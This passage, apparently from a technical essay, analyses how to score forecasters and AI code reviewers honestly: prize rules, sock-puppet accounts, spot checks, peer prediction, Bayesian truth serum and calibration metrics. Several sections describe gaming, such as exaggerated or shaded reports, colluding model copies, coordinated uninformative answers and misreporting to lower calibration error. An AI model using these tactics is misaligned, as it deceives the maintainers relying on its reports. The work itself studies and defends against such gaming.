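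Summing scores also has a drawback, because it rewards answering more questions. In the same tournament, a bot that averaged 18.3 points finished behind one that averaged 16.0 but answered about 65 more questions. Forecasters can also gain points by entering roughly the crowd's forecast on questions they know nothing about. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a dispute over an earlier Metaculus rule that on average gave people points just for making a prediction. Critics said it encouraged thoughtless forecasts, and Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that more predictions make the site more useful.

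Metaculus has also ranked people by an average, on a separate leaderboard meant to recognise those who research a few questions deeply. The sum seems the better rule for bots, which can easily answer every question.

Rewarding participation can also break the score itself. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question stayed open, so an early settlement gave the first forecasts more weight. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. A forecast for those two weeks counts in full if the event happens, and for only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. The best report r therefore minimises

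$$0.1\,(1-r)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,r^2$$

which gives r = 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. Weighting each day by the question's planned length would make the score proper again. The cost is that questions that settle early then count for less, which confused new users on Metaculus.

### Several accounts with one owner

If one developer owns five of the twenty equally good bots in a competition, that developer has a 25% chance of coming first. A developer who keeps submitting new versions also gets more chances to win without building a better bot. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who argues that when a benchmark tests several AI systems every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument, but the arithmetic is sound.

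Coordinated accounts can do much better than that. In the contest with nine rivals at 70%, someone with two accounts could report 71% from one and 69% from the other, and win whether or not the patch passes. Over ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 accounts could cover every possible combination of answers, so one of them would have a perfect record. Few people would go to that trouble, but copies of a language model could do it easily.

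The lottery rewards people for opening extra accounts, because every account starts with an equal chance of winning. An owner who enters two accounts against nine equally good rivals wins 2/11 of the time, or 18%, instead of 10% with one account. But on a single question, the owner gains nothing by coordinating the two accounts' reports. If one account deliberately misreports, the chance it loses is split equally among all the other accounts, including the rivals', so the owner does best when both accounts are honest.

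An owner can also use bad accounts to make a good one look better. If a forecaster scores 0.85 and nine others average 0.80, the forecaster's relative score is 0.05. Adding nine puppet accounts that score 0.30 each raises that relative score to 0.30. The puppets also help everyone else who answered the same questions, so Sempere and Lawsen note that the trick works best on questions that few others have chosen. Scoring forecasters against a fixed baseline instead of each other prevents the trick, but the scores then no longer correct for question difficulty.

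The obvious rule is to limit each person to one entry, or two as in the Kaggle contest. Enforcing the limit requires identity checks, which put off casual entrants. The limit also prevents useful comparisons between versions of the same system. Metaculus kept those comparisons in its spring 2026 tournament by running 62 of the 173 bots itself and excluding them from the $50,000 prize pool.

A limit on entries won't stop different owners from colluding. Similar reports are poor evidence of collusion among AI systems, because many developers build on the same few models. The organiser could treat closely matching bots as a single entry, but that would penalise developers who independently reached the same good forecasts.

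### Reputation without prizes

Forecasters still want to come first when there is no prize money. Sempere and Lawsen observe that forecasters on these sites put in long and mostly unpaid hours. The title of Superforecaster, which Good Judgment gives to the top 2% on its public site, also carries prestige. Sempere and Lawsen quote one of the best forecasters on another site, CSET-Foretell, on a question about antitrust lawsuits. He said he would get many points if the answer was yes, and a no would probably come only years later, when he would no longer care about his score. This is only one person's remark, but it shows that points can affect a report even when accuracy is supposed to be the goal.

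Competition can also discourage people from sharing what they know. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus left comments on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. The low rate could have other causes, such as the time it takes to write comments. But one top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he had started commenting less because sharing was against his interests, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. This suggests that competition discourages sharing even without prize money, and that prizes add to the effect. No study seems to have tested this directly by running the same contest with and without a public ranking.

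Sempere and Lawsen suggest rewarding a group for its joint score, which gives its members a reason to share information. They also suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though the organiser might then have to offer more money to replace the lost prestige. Without anonymity, even a lottery that rewards honest reports can fail, because a forecaster may care more about publicly having the best score than about winning the draw.

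Forecasters who care about their reputation may exaggerate, or they may move towards the consensus for fear of being conspicuously wrong, so readers can't assume that reports are too extreme. Exaggeration can also help the group. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* finds that in contests to predict a quantity, competition makes forecasters exaggerate their private information, which makes the crowd's forecast more accurate than honest reports would. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* replies that this result is about simple averages, and that better ways of combining forecasts can take advantage of honest reports.

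A ranking can favour exaggeration even if nobody is trying to win. Among equally well-informed forecasters, those who exaggerate have more variable scores, so more of them end up near the top and near the bottom. People then notice and copy the ones at the top. Similarly, a developer who releases whichever version of a language model ranked first will tend to pick one that exaggerated and was lucky.

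## Reviews that are never settled

A leaderboard can rank reviewers only on claims that someone eventually finds to be true or false, and many reviews make claims that nobody ever checks. A maintainer may merge a patch that nobody tests thoroughly, and a conference may reject a paper whose main result nobody tries to reproduce. To score such reviews, an organiser can pay to have a few of them checked, judge them against a proxy for the truth, or compare the reviewers with one another.

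### Checking one claim in ten

Suppose a thorough check is so expensive that the maintainer can afford it for only a share e of the patches. The maintainer collects all the reports, picks patches at random to check, and divides each resulting score by e, the same correction that keeps decision markets honest. A report that would earn S under full checking then earns on average

$$e \times \frac{S}{e} + (1-e)\times 0 = S$$

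At e = 0.1, each checked report counts ten times over.

The division isn't needed if the score is the reviewer's only reward, because a tenth of a proper score is still proper. It matters when the reviewer also has an outside reward. In the earlier example, a reviewer who gained 0.02 points of approval for every 0.1 it added to its report did best by exaggerating by 0.1. If the maintainer checks a tenth of the patches and doesn't scale up the scores, the same reviewer does best by exaggerating ten times as much, so it claims certainty every time.

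Scaling up keeps the average payment the same but makes individual payments much more variable. The table shows payments to a reviewer who correctly believes the probability is 90% and reports it, when the score is one minus the squared error.

| Payment scheme | Checked, passes | Checked, fails | Not checked | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every patch | 0.99 | 0.19 | n/a | 0.91 | 0.24 |
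| Check a tenth, pay ten times the score | 9.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.91 | 2.83 |
| Pay one point, check a tenth, deduct ten times the squared error | 0.9 | −7.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The last scheme is much less erratic than the second, but the reviewer sometimes has to pay the maintainer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, note that a harsh enough penalty lets an organiser check very few claims, but that most real payment schemes can't go below zero. Noise also raises the payment needed to get the same effort. In a two-person contest they analyse, the prize has to double if partial checking adds three times as much variance as the quality of the work already has.

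Checking fewer patches also makes it harder to tell reviewers apart. If the maintainer checks only ten patches out of a hundred, luck can hide a shaded report as easily as if there had been only ten patches.

The maintainer can check some kinds of report more often than others. For example, it could check half of the reports above 90% and a twentieth of the rest, as long as it divides each score by the rate that applied to that report. The reviewer must not be able to predict which patches the maintainer will check, and must believe that the checks will happen.

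Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe a similar system for students who grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant regrades some of the essays. A student's reward for grading those depends on agreeing with the assistant, and the reward for the rest is fixed. The assistants' grades can contain errors, as long as the errors aren't biased. An earlier study found that the system worked well over three years of a large class.

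### Replications and other stand-ins

For a scientific claim, even one full check may be impossible, but other researchers can repeat the experiment. A successful replication is not the same as a true claim. Say a replication succeeds 90% of the time if the claim is true and 2.5% of the time if it is false. A reviewer who believes the claim with probability p should give the replication a chance of

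$$0.9\,p + 0.025\,(1-p)$$

of succeeding. At p = 60% this is 55%. If the organiser asks for the probability that the claim is true but scores the answer against the replication, the best report is 55%, which isn't what the reviewer believes about the claim. It is better to ask about the replication and convert the answer afterwards, if anyone knows the two success rates.

Researchers have run betting markets on replications for over a decade. Dreber and colleagues ran the first large test in 2015, on replications of psychology studies, and the prices predicted the results better than a survey of the same traders. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled data from four projects covering 103 findings in *Predicting replicability*. According to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, the pooled markets were right 73% of the time and a survey measure 66%. A market price above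 50 counted as a prediction of success. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* puts the success rate in large replication projects at around 50%.

Later studies do not consistently favour markets over surveys:

| Study | Markets | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Four pooled projects | 73% right | 66% right |
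| Claims from COVID-19 preprints | 69% right, correlation with outcomes 0.41 | 72% right, correlation 0.49 |
| 28 replications, published in 2026 | correlation 0.43 | correlation 0.26 |

The second row comes from *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. Its organisers set each market's opening price from the p-value in the original paper, a standard measure of statistical evidence. Those opening prices were right 76% of the time, so there is no sign that trading improved on them. The third row comes from *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026). The markets predicted that 70% of the studies would replicate and the survey predicted 65%, but only 57% did. With 28 studies, even the markets' larger error could be due to chance.

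An organiser who only wants an estimate can therefore start with a survey, which is simpler to run. Either way, someone has to carry out the replications, which is expensive. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a programme that involved 865 researchers. The programme's main replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims, of which 151 replicated.

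Participants can also supply the evidence that settles a claim. Hossain and colleagues propose this for questions such as which of two language models is better at a task. Traders submit test questions along with their bets, and the market closes after a fixed number of questions. The organiser then draws the winning model at random, with odds that favour the one that answered more questions correctly. Because the draw is random, one more question changes the odds only slightly, so traders have little to gain by holding back questions that hurt their side.

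Some stand-ins for a settled outcome are other people's opinions. In *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) had people bet on the results of the Research Excellence Framework, where expert panels rate the work of British universities. These bets reward traders for predicting the panels' ratings, whether or not the ratings are right. Peer prediction has the same limitation, since it scores reviewers against the opinions of their fellow reviewers.

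### Paying reviewers by comparison with one another

The simplest form of peer prediction gives a reviewer a point if its verdict matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Suppose 90% of patches are good, and each reviewer's inspection gives the right verdict 80% of the time, with errors independent of its colleagues' errors. When a reviewer finds a bug, there is only a 31% chance that the bug is real, because good patches are so common that most alarms are false. The chance that a colleague also reports a bug is 38%, so the reviewer has a 38% chance of earning the point by honestly reporting "bug" and a 62% chance by reporting "no bug". A reviewer who finds nothing also does best to report "no bug", so every reviewer gives the same answer and the maintainer learns nothing from the reviews.

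Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this in 2005 by scoring the forecast that a verdict implies. A reviewer who finds a bug expects a colleague to report one 38% of the time, and a reviewer who finds nothing expects it 22% of the time. The maintainer converts "bug" into a forecast of 38% and "no bug" into 22%, then uses the Brier score to compare that forecast with the colleague's verdict. If a reviewer finds a bug but says "no bug", its forecast is 17 points below what it believes, which worsens its score by 0.028 on average. Honest reporting therefore gives the reviewer the best expected score, provided that the colleague is honest too.

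To do this, the maintainer has to know the 38% and the 22%. A scheme by Faltings and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe, needs only the frequency of each verdict. A reviewer who agrees with another gets one point divided by the frequency of their shared verdict. In the example, 26% of all verdicts are "bug". A reviewer who found a bug expects 0.38/0.26 = 1.48 points for reporting it and 0.62/0.74 = 0.83 for saying "no bug". The larger reward for matching on a rare verdict makes up for the lower chance of a match.

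### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets the missing numbers from the reviewers themselves. Each reviewer gives a verdict and predicts what share of the others will give each verdict. The verdict then earns an information score,

$$\ln\frac{\text{share who gave this verdict}}{\text{average prediction of that share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. The score is positive if the verdict is more common than the reviewers predicted. The prediction earns a separate score, a version of the logarithmic rule, which is highest if the reviewer predicts the actual shares. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, note that if the two parts count equally, all the reviewers' scores add up to zero, whatever they report.

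With a large group of honest reviewers and the same numbers as before, the information scores are:

| | Patch is good | Patch has a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Share who report a bug | 20% | 80% |
| Average prediction of that share | 24% | 34% |
| Score for saying "bug" | −0.19 | +0.85 |
| Score for saying "no bug" | +0.07 | −1.17 |

A reviewer who found a bug thinks there is a 31% chance that the bug is real. The reviewer expects 0.31 × 0.85 − 0.69 × 0.19 = 0.13 points for saying "bug" and −0.31 for saying "no bug", so it should report the bug even though it expects most of its colleagues to disagree. A reviewer who found nothing expects −0.17 points for "bug" and 0.04 for "no bug", so it should also answer honestly, with "no bug".

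This argument depends on two main assumptions. The first is a common prior, meaning that before looking at the patch, all the reviewers agree on how common bugs are and how reliable inspections are. The second is that their inspections are independent given the patch's true state. Prelec's version also needs a very large group, although later versions work with small ones.

The assumptions fail for the reviewer a maintainer would most want to hear from, one that knows something its colleagues don't. Such a reviewer might find a subtle timing bug, be sure it is real, and expect only 10% of its colleagues to notice it. Under the scheme of Miller and colleagues, it does best to say "no bug", because the 22% forecast is closer to 10% than the 38% forecast is. The truth serum would give it about −0.7 points for reporting the bug and +0.1 for keeping quiet, if the reviewers who missed the bug make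 their usual predictions.

*Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) avoids the need for a common prior by having the reviewer bet on whether this patch will get a higher or lower approval rate from the other reviewers than a randomly chosen patch. A reviewer who found a bug thinks this patch is 31% likely to be bad and the other patch 10%. That makes it four times as likely that only this patch is bad as that only the other one is, so the reviewer should bet on "lower". The prize is fixed, so attitudes to risk don't matter. Reviewers can disagree about how common bugs are, but each must consider the two patches equally promising before reviewing.

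### When nobody looks at the patch

All of these schemes reward honesty only if the other reviewers are honest. If every colleague says "no bug" without looking, a reviewer gains nothing by looking. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports contain no information and no reviewer can do better by changing its own behaviour. In the example, honest reviewers under the scheme of Miller and colleagues get an average penalty of 0.19 points, while reviewers who always say "no bug" do no work and get a lower penalty of 0.05. Under the truth serum, both groups average zero, but the reviewers who always say "no bug" save the effort of inspecting.

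Some schemes pay honest reviewers more than those who all give the same answer. But Gao and colleagues point out that reviewers can also coordinate on something easy to see, such as an essay's length or its number of typing errors. Their verdicts then vary between items and agree perfectly, as they might if the reviewers had read carefully. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the reviewers' reports can guarantee that honest reviewing pays best, unless the organiser knows in advance what patterns of agreement to expect from honest work. In several experiments people told the truth, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

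Random checks remove this problem because they compare the report with the truth, or at least with a trusted opinion. Gao and colleagues find that, for the schemes they study, the organiser needs fewer checks if unchecked reports earn a fixed payment than if they are scored by peer prediction. Peer prediction pays reviewers who coordinate without reading, so the checks also have to outweigh that temptation, which a fixed payment doesn't create.

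Xu and colleagues dispute how general this is. They cite simulations in which peer prediction motivated effort about as well as checking 20% of the tasks, when the other workers were already trying fairly hard. But their own model assumes that everyone reports honestly and covers only how hard they work, so it can't predict what happens if the reviewers start to coordinate. A maintainer who can afford any checks should pay for those first.

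### Truth serum for language models

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested whether the truth serum helps combine language models' verdicts. Four models judged 871 code-review items, and every version of the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. The differences are statistically significant but affect very few items. The reported p-values match those of an exact test in which six to nine of the 871 verdicts changed, all for the worse.

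Calibration did improve, however, with an expected calibration error 21% to 32% lower than with majority voting. Liu explains that the truth serum pulls extreme confidence towards the middle, which slightly lowers accuracy but reduces overconfidence. If four models that share a blind spot all vote the same way, the vote share is 100%, and almost any reduction will bring it closer to how often they are right. A maintainer might therefore get the same benefit from a simpler correction.

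Liu blames the loss of accuracy partly on language models learning from much the same text. They tend to make the same mistakes as a result, so four matching verdicts may be little better than one. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in five open models in *Consensus is Not Verification*. When several models got a question from a standard set of mathematics problems wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The models' answers were correlated even when the researchers showed them random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, with correlations as high as 0.35 between some pairs.

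Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried choosing whichever answer was more popular than the models had predicted. This can beat a majority vote if a minority knows the truth and also knows that most others will get it wrong. The models rarely included such a minority. On one set of very hard questions, choosing the opposite of the method's answer was right 80% of the time. On the other sets, doing so was no better than chance, so reversing the rule doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports a more promising result. It uses many questions to estimate how the models' answers are correlated, without needing the right answers, and proves that a rule using those correlations has an advantage over majority voting.

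### Peer prediction as a training reward

Two other studies used peer prediction to train models, with much better results. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, score an answer by how much it helps a third model, called the expert, to predict another model's answer to the same question. The score is

$$\ln \Pr(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \ln \Pr(\text{other answer})$$

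with both probabilities taken from the expert. If reading the first answer doubles the probability that the expert gives to the second, the first earns ln 2, or 0.69 points.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair, without using an answer key. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The method also worked better than training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

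The results depend heavily on the choice of expert. In a separate test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can work out the answer for itself, so it learns less from an honest answer. They recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth. Results also vary by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge.

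Collusion is still a danger. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. Collusion worked less well with a much smaller expert.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum itself as a training reward to reduce sycophancy. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of answers from one model, along with predictions of how the group would answer, and scored the answers against each other. The model changed its answer under pressure from a user 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

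The truth serum may not have worked for the reason the theory gives. A related scheme that gives higher rewards for rarer answers, without asking for predictions, also reduced sycophancy. Two versions of the truth serum designed for small groups did not reduce it, although honesty is an equilibrium under both. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suggest that the extra reward for rare answers produces the effect, but they call this a conjecture because they compared only four schemes on one dataset.

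These successes are compatible with Liu's negative result because the tasks were different. Liu needed the truth serum to find the right answer when most of the models were wrong, but a shared mistake looks the same as shared knowledge. In the training studies, the method only had to separate what a model knows from a distorted version of it. The deceptive and sycophantic models could often have given the right answer, which the honest answers in the group showed.

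Shared training helps satisfy the first of the two assumptions but undermines the second. Samples from a single model automatically have a common prior, as Mytsyk and colleagues note, and they are drawn independently from the model's belief. But they aren't independent given the truth, because an error in that belief affects all of them. Peer prediction can therefore encourage a model to report its belief, but it can't correct that belief. A maintainer could use it to stop a reviewer from flattering programmers, but not to find bugs that all the reviewers miss.

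The random-string experiment also suggests a risk in longer training. Models that already make the same arbitrary choices could learn to coordinate on them without communicating. Occasional checks against real outcomes would show whether this was happening.

### Conference peer review

Many conferences ask reviewers to state their confidence, but nobody seems to have published a trial in which a conference scored those statements and rewarded reviewers accordingly. The closest recent work scores the text of the reviews. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. A language model asked to judge quality agreed best with human ratings, but writers could raise its scores without adding any content. Scores that measured how much information a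 text shared with a reference text, such as another review of the same paper, were harder to manipulate. That method assumes that the two texts are independent given the paper, which is doubtful if both reviewers used the same chatbot.

A conference could start by asking each reviewer for the probability that a second, independent panel would accept the paper, and then convening that panel for a random tenth of the submissions. Reviewers would have a reason to forecast the panel's decision honestly, but the scores on their forecasts would not show whether the panel recognises good papers.

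## Measuring calibration, and why it should not be the thing paid for

Once a maintainer has had some patches checked, it can compare the reviewer's probabilities with what happened. Suppose the reviewer used only four numbers, ten times each:

| Report | Patches | Passed | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 15 points |
| 65% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 15 points |
| 85% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 15 points |
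| 95% | 10 | 10 | 100% | 5 points |

A reliability diagram plots these rows as points, with the reported confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If a reviewer is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. This reviewer was overconfident at 65% and 85%, where the points fall below the diagonal. The other two points lie above it.

ECE condenses the diagram into a single number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

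$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|r_k - f_k|$$

Bin k contains n_k of the N claims, r_k is their average report, and f_k is the share that came true. This reviewer's ECE is (15 + 15 + 15 + 5)/4 = 12.5 points.

Most reviewers use many different numbers, so the maintainer has to decide which reports to group together. Suppose there are two bins, one from 50% to 75% and one from 75% to 100%. In the first, the average report and the pass rate are both 60%, so the gap is zero. In the second, the average report is 90% and the pass rate is 85%, so the gap is 5 points. The ECE falls to 2.5 points for the same reviews because the errors at 55% and 65% cancel out.

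The choice of bins can reverse a comparison between models. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. The relationship between calibration error and the quality of a classifier's predictions reversed when they used 5 bins instead of 2,000. An ECE therefore means little unless its publisher also gives the bins and the number of claims.

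### How much of the gap is luck

A perfectly calibrated reviewer who gives 80% to twenty patches should expect sixteen to pass, but exactly sixteen will pass only 22% of the time. On average, the observed frequency misses 80% by about 7 points. ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error, so chance can only make a perfectly calibrated reviewer look worse. Reducing the average gap to 0.7 points would take about 2,000 patches.

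Using more bins makes the problem worse because each bin holds fewer claims. If a perfectly calibrated reviewer spreads 200 reports evenly between 0% and 100%, its ECE will average about 7 points with ten bins and 3 points with two. But wide bins can hide real errors, as they may have done in the first example, so no number of bins is right for every purpose.

The maintainer can draw an error bar around each point on the diagram. For n independent claims at report r, the standard error is

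$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For ten patches at 65%, this is 15 points, so five passes out of ten is an unremarkable result.

The maintainer can test the whole record at once by simulating a calibrated reviewer. The simulation treats each reported probability as the true one, draws a random outcome for every patch and computes the ECE, then repeats this thousands of times. For the forty reviews above, the simulated ECE averages about 10 points and is at least 12.5 about 34% of the time, so the record is no evidence of miscalibration. By contrast, the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave patches a 73% chance of passing on average, but 35% passed. With about a hundred patches, that gap is more than seven standard errors.

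Resampling the settled claims gives a range for the ECE itself, although the range tends to be too high when the true error is close to zero. All of these methods treat the patches as independent. If ten patches rely on the same faulty library, they provide closer to one claim's worth of evidence than ten, so the maintainer should resample them as a group.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973, Allan Murphy derived the split of the Brier score that the five reviewers illustrated earlier. To see how it works, take all the claims with the same report r_k, of which a share f_k came true. Their average Brier score is

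$$f_k(1-r_k)^2 + (1-f_k)\,r_k^2 = (r_k-f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$$

Averaging over all the groups, and writing f for the overall share of claims that came true, gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(r_k-f_k)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

The terms are miscalibration, resolution and the uncertainty of the outcomes. Two reviewers can have the same total for very different reasons. Here both have judged the same hundred patches, of which sixty pass:

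| | Cautious reviewer | Blunt reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher report | 80% on 50 patches (40 pass) | 100% on 50 patches (45 pass) |
| Lower report | 40% on 50 patches (20 pass) | 0% on 50 patches (15 pass) |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.05 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0 points | 20 points |

The cautious reviewer has a perfect calibration record, but the blunt one is more useful. A maintainer with time to recheck fifty patches would cover 35 of the 40 bad ones by checking the blunt reviewer's lower group, compared with 30 by checking the cautious reviewer's. The maintainer can also correct the blunt reviewer's numbers by reading "100%" as 90% and "0%" as 30%, which lowers that reviewer's Brier score to 0.15. Relabelling can't improve the cautious reviewer's score. A reader with enough settled claims can correct poor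 calibration if the reviewer keeps making the same errors, but can't add resolution that the reports lack.

The split is exact only if every claim in a group has the same report, and small groups distort it. If every report is different, each group contains one claim, so its observed frequency is 0% or 100%. The formula then gives even a reviewer who guesses at random the highest possible resolution and counts its whole Brier score as miscalibration.

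### Improving the record by misreporting

Suppose the maintainer pays a bonus for a low ECE. The reviewer has given ten patches a 70% chance of passing, and only five have passed. It is 99% sure the next patch will pass. Reporting 99% would leave the 20-point gap in the 70% group unchanged, but reporting 70% would almost certainly add a pass to the group and narrow the gap. If the reviewer does this for seven such patches and they all pass, the group stands at 12 out of 17, or 71%, and the gap has almost disappeared. The maintainer now has seven sound patches marked as doubtful. Under the Brier score, each false report would have worsened the reviewer's score by 0.084 points on average.

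*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where this trick works perfectly. Suppose patches arrive in threes: one with a 50% chance of passing, then one that will certainly fail, then one that will certainly pass. The reviewer reports 50% on the first. If it passes, the reviewer also reports 50% on the certain failure. If it fails, the reviewer reports 50% on the certain pass instead. Each set then adds one pass and one failure to the 50% group, so the ECE is exactly zero. After thirty sets, an honest reviewer's 50% group would be off by about 7 points through luck alone.

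The maintainer can prevent such repairs by collecting every report before settling any of them. But a reviewer can still lower its ECE by giving the same number every time. Suppose a hundred patches have true probabilities drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%, and an honest reviewer knows each one exactly. If each distinct report counts as its own group, the honest reviewer's ECE averages 33 points. With ten bins, it averages about 10. A reviewer who reports 50% on every patch without looking averages about 4.

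This happens because errors in opposite directions cancel within one large group. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing all the reports with their average never increases the ECE, or any of the other standard calibration measures they consider, whatever the outcomes. A developer who selects models by ECE may therefore choose the one whose confidence varies least.

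### Calibrated without knowing anything

A reviewer who always reports 50% is calibrated only if about half of the patches pass. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing how often the event happens. Their result holds even if an adversary chooses each outcome after studying all the earlier forecasts and outcomes.

The forecaster has to choose its reports partly at random. If its method were predictable, the adversary could prevent the event whenever the report was 50% or more and cause it whenever the report was lower, which would ruin the forecaster's calibration.

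A later, simpler form of the argument shows how randomising helps. The forecaster rounds its reports to multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each. Suppose two more claims reported at 60% have come true than should have, and one fewer at 70%. The forecaster then reports 60% with probability one third and 70% with probability two thirds. If the next claim is true, it makes the 60% tally worse or the 70% tally better, depending on which number was reported. If the claim is false, the effects are reversed. Because the larger error gets the smaller probability, the two effects nearly balance whichever outcome the adversary picks.

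Unless some tally is already exactly right, the forecaster can always find two neighbouring reports where claims at the lower one have come true too often and claims at the higher one too rarely. Claims reported at 0% can't come true too rarely, and claims reported at 100% can't come true too often, so the error must change direction somewhere in between. A finer grid of reports brings the record closer to perfect calibration but requires more claims.

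In Foster and Vohra's method, the average gap shrinks with the cube root of the number of claims, so halving the gap takes about eight times as many claims. An honest forecaster who knows the true probability of a repeated event needs only four times as many. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, describe later work that slightly improves on the cube-root rate and proves that no method can match the honest forecaster's rate against every adversary.

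A good long-run calibration record therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer has opened a single patch. The forecaster bases its reports entirely on its own record, so the method doesn't help it distinguish the next patch from the last one.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

The Brier score already rewards honest reports, but it doesn't measure calibration alone, since even a perfectly calibrated reviewer's score doesn't usually approach zero as the record grows. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that approaches zero for calibrated forecasters as the record grows (completeness), stays above zero for miscalibrated ones (soundness), and has its lowest expected value when the forecaster reports the true probabilities (truthfulness). A forecaster can only act on its own belief, so in practice a truthful measure rewards reporting it.

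Haghtalab and colleagues found that none of the existing measures they examined had all three properties. They started from the smooth calibration error, which avoids sharp boundaries by letting nearby reports count together. They calculated it on a random subset of the claims, giving each claim a 50% chance of inclusion, and averaged over the possible subsets. A forecaster who adds a false report to cancel an old error can't count on both being included. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is never more than a fixed multiple of the lowest possible one. This rules out the enormous advantage a liar can have under ECE, but some lies may still reduce a forecaster's expected penalty.

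Hartline and colleagues achieved exact truthfulness for the simpler case in which the outcomes are independent and all the reports are in before any claim settles. Their measure picks a random dividing line q between 0 and 1 and puts the claims into two groups, with reports below q in one and the rest in the other. It then averages over every possible line:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{r_i<q}(r_i-y_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{r_i\ge q}(r_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

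where y is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if not. Each group's expected squared total has two parts. One is the squared sum of the gaps between reports and true probabilities, which is zero for an honest reviewer. The other comes from luck and equals the sum of p(1 − p) over the group's claims, because the variances of independent outcomes add up. The luck from both groups together always comes to

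$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

wherever the line falls, so the reviewer can't reduce it by moving claims from one group to the other. It can under ECE, where pooling everything in one group makes the effect of luck much smaller.

For the hundred patches with random probabilities, the honest reviewer's expected error under the two-bin measure is 0.0017, and the reviewer who always reports 50% gets 0.0025. These figures are their expected Brier scores, 0.167 and 0.25, divided by the number of patches. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that, of two calibrated forecasters, the better informed one never gets a higher expected error under a truthful measure of this kind. In their tests on image classifiers, the truthful measures showed the same trend with 5 bins as with 2,000.

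The drawback of completeness is that the difference between those two reviewers shrinks toward zero as the record grows. After 10,000 patches, the errors would be 0.000017 and 0.000025, a difference too small to motivate anyone to inspect a patch. The numbers are also harder to interpret than an ECE in percentage points, and the proof of truthfulness fails if the outcomes depend on one another.

An agent that chooses its own answer could still use the trick of giving a surely wrong answer with 0% confidence. Lu and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. For a single answer with confidence r, the corrected error is

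$$(r-\text{outcome})^2 + (1-\text{outcome})$$

which is exactly one minus the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

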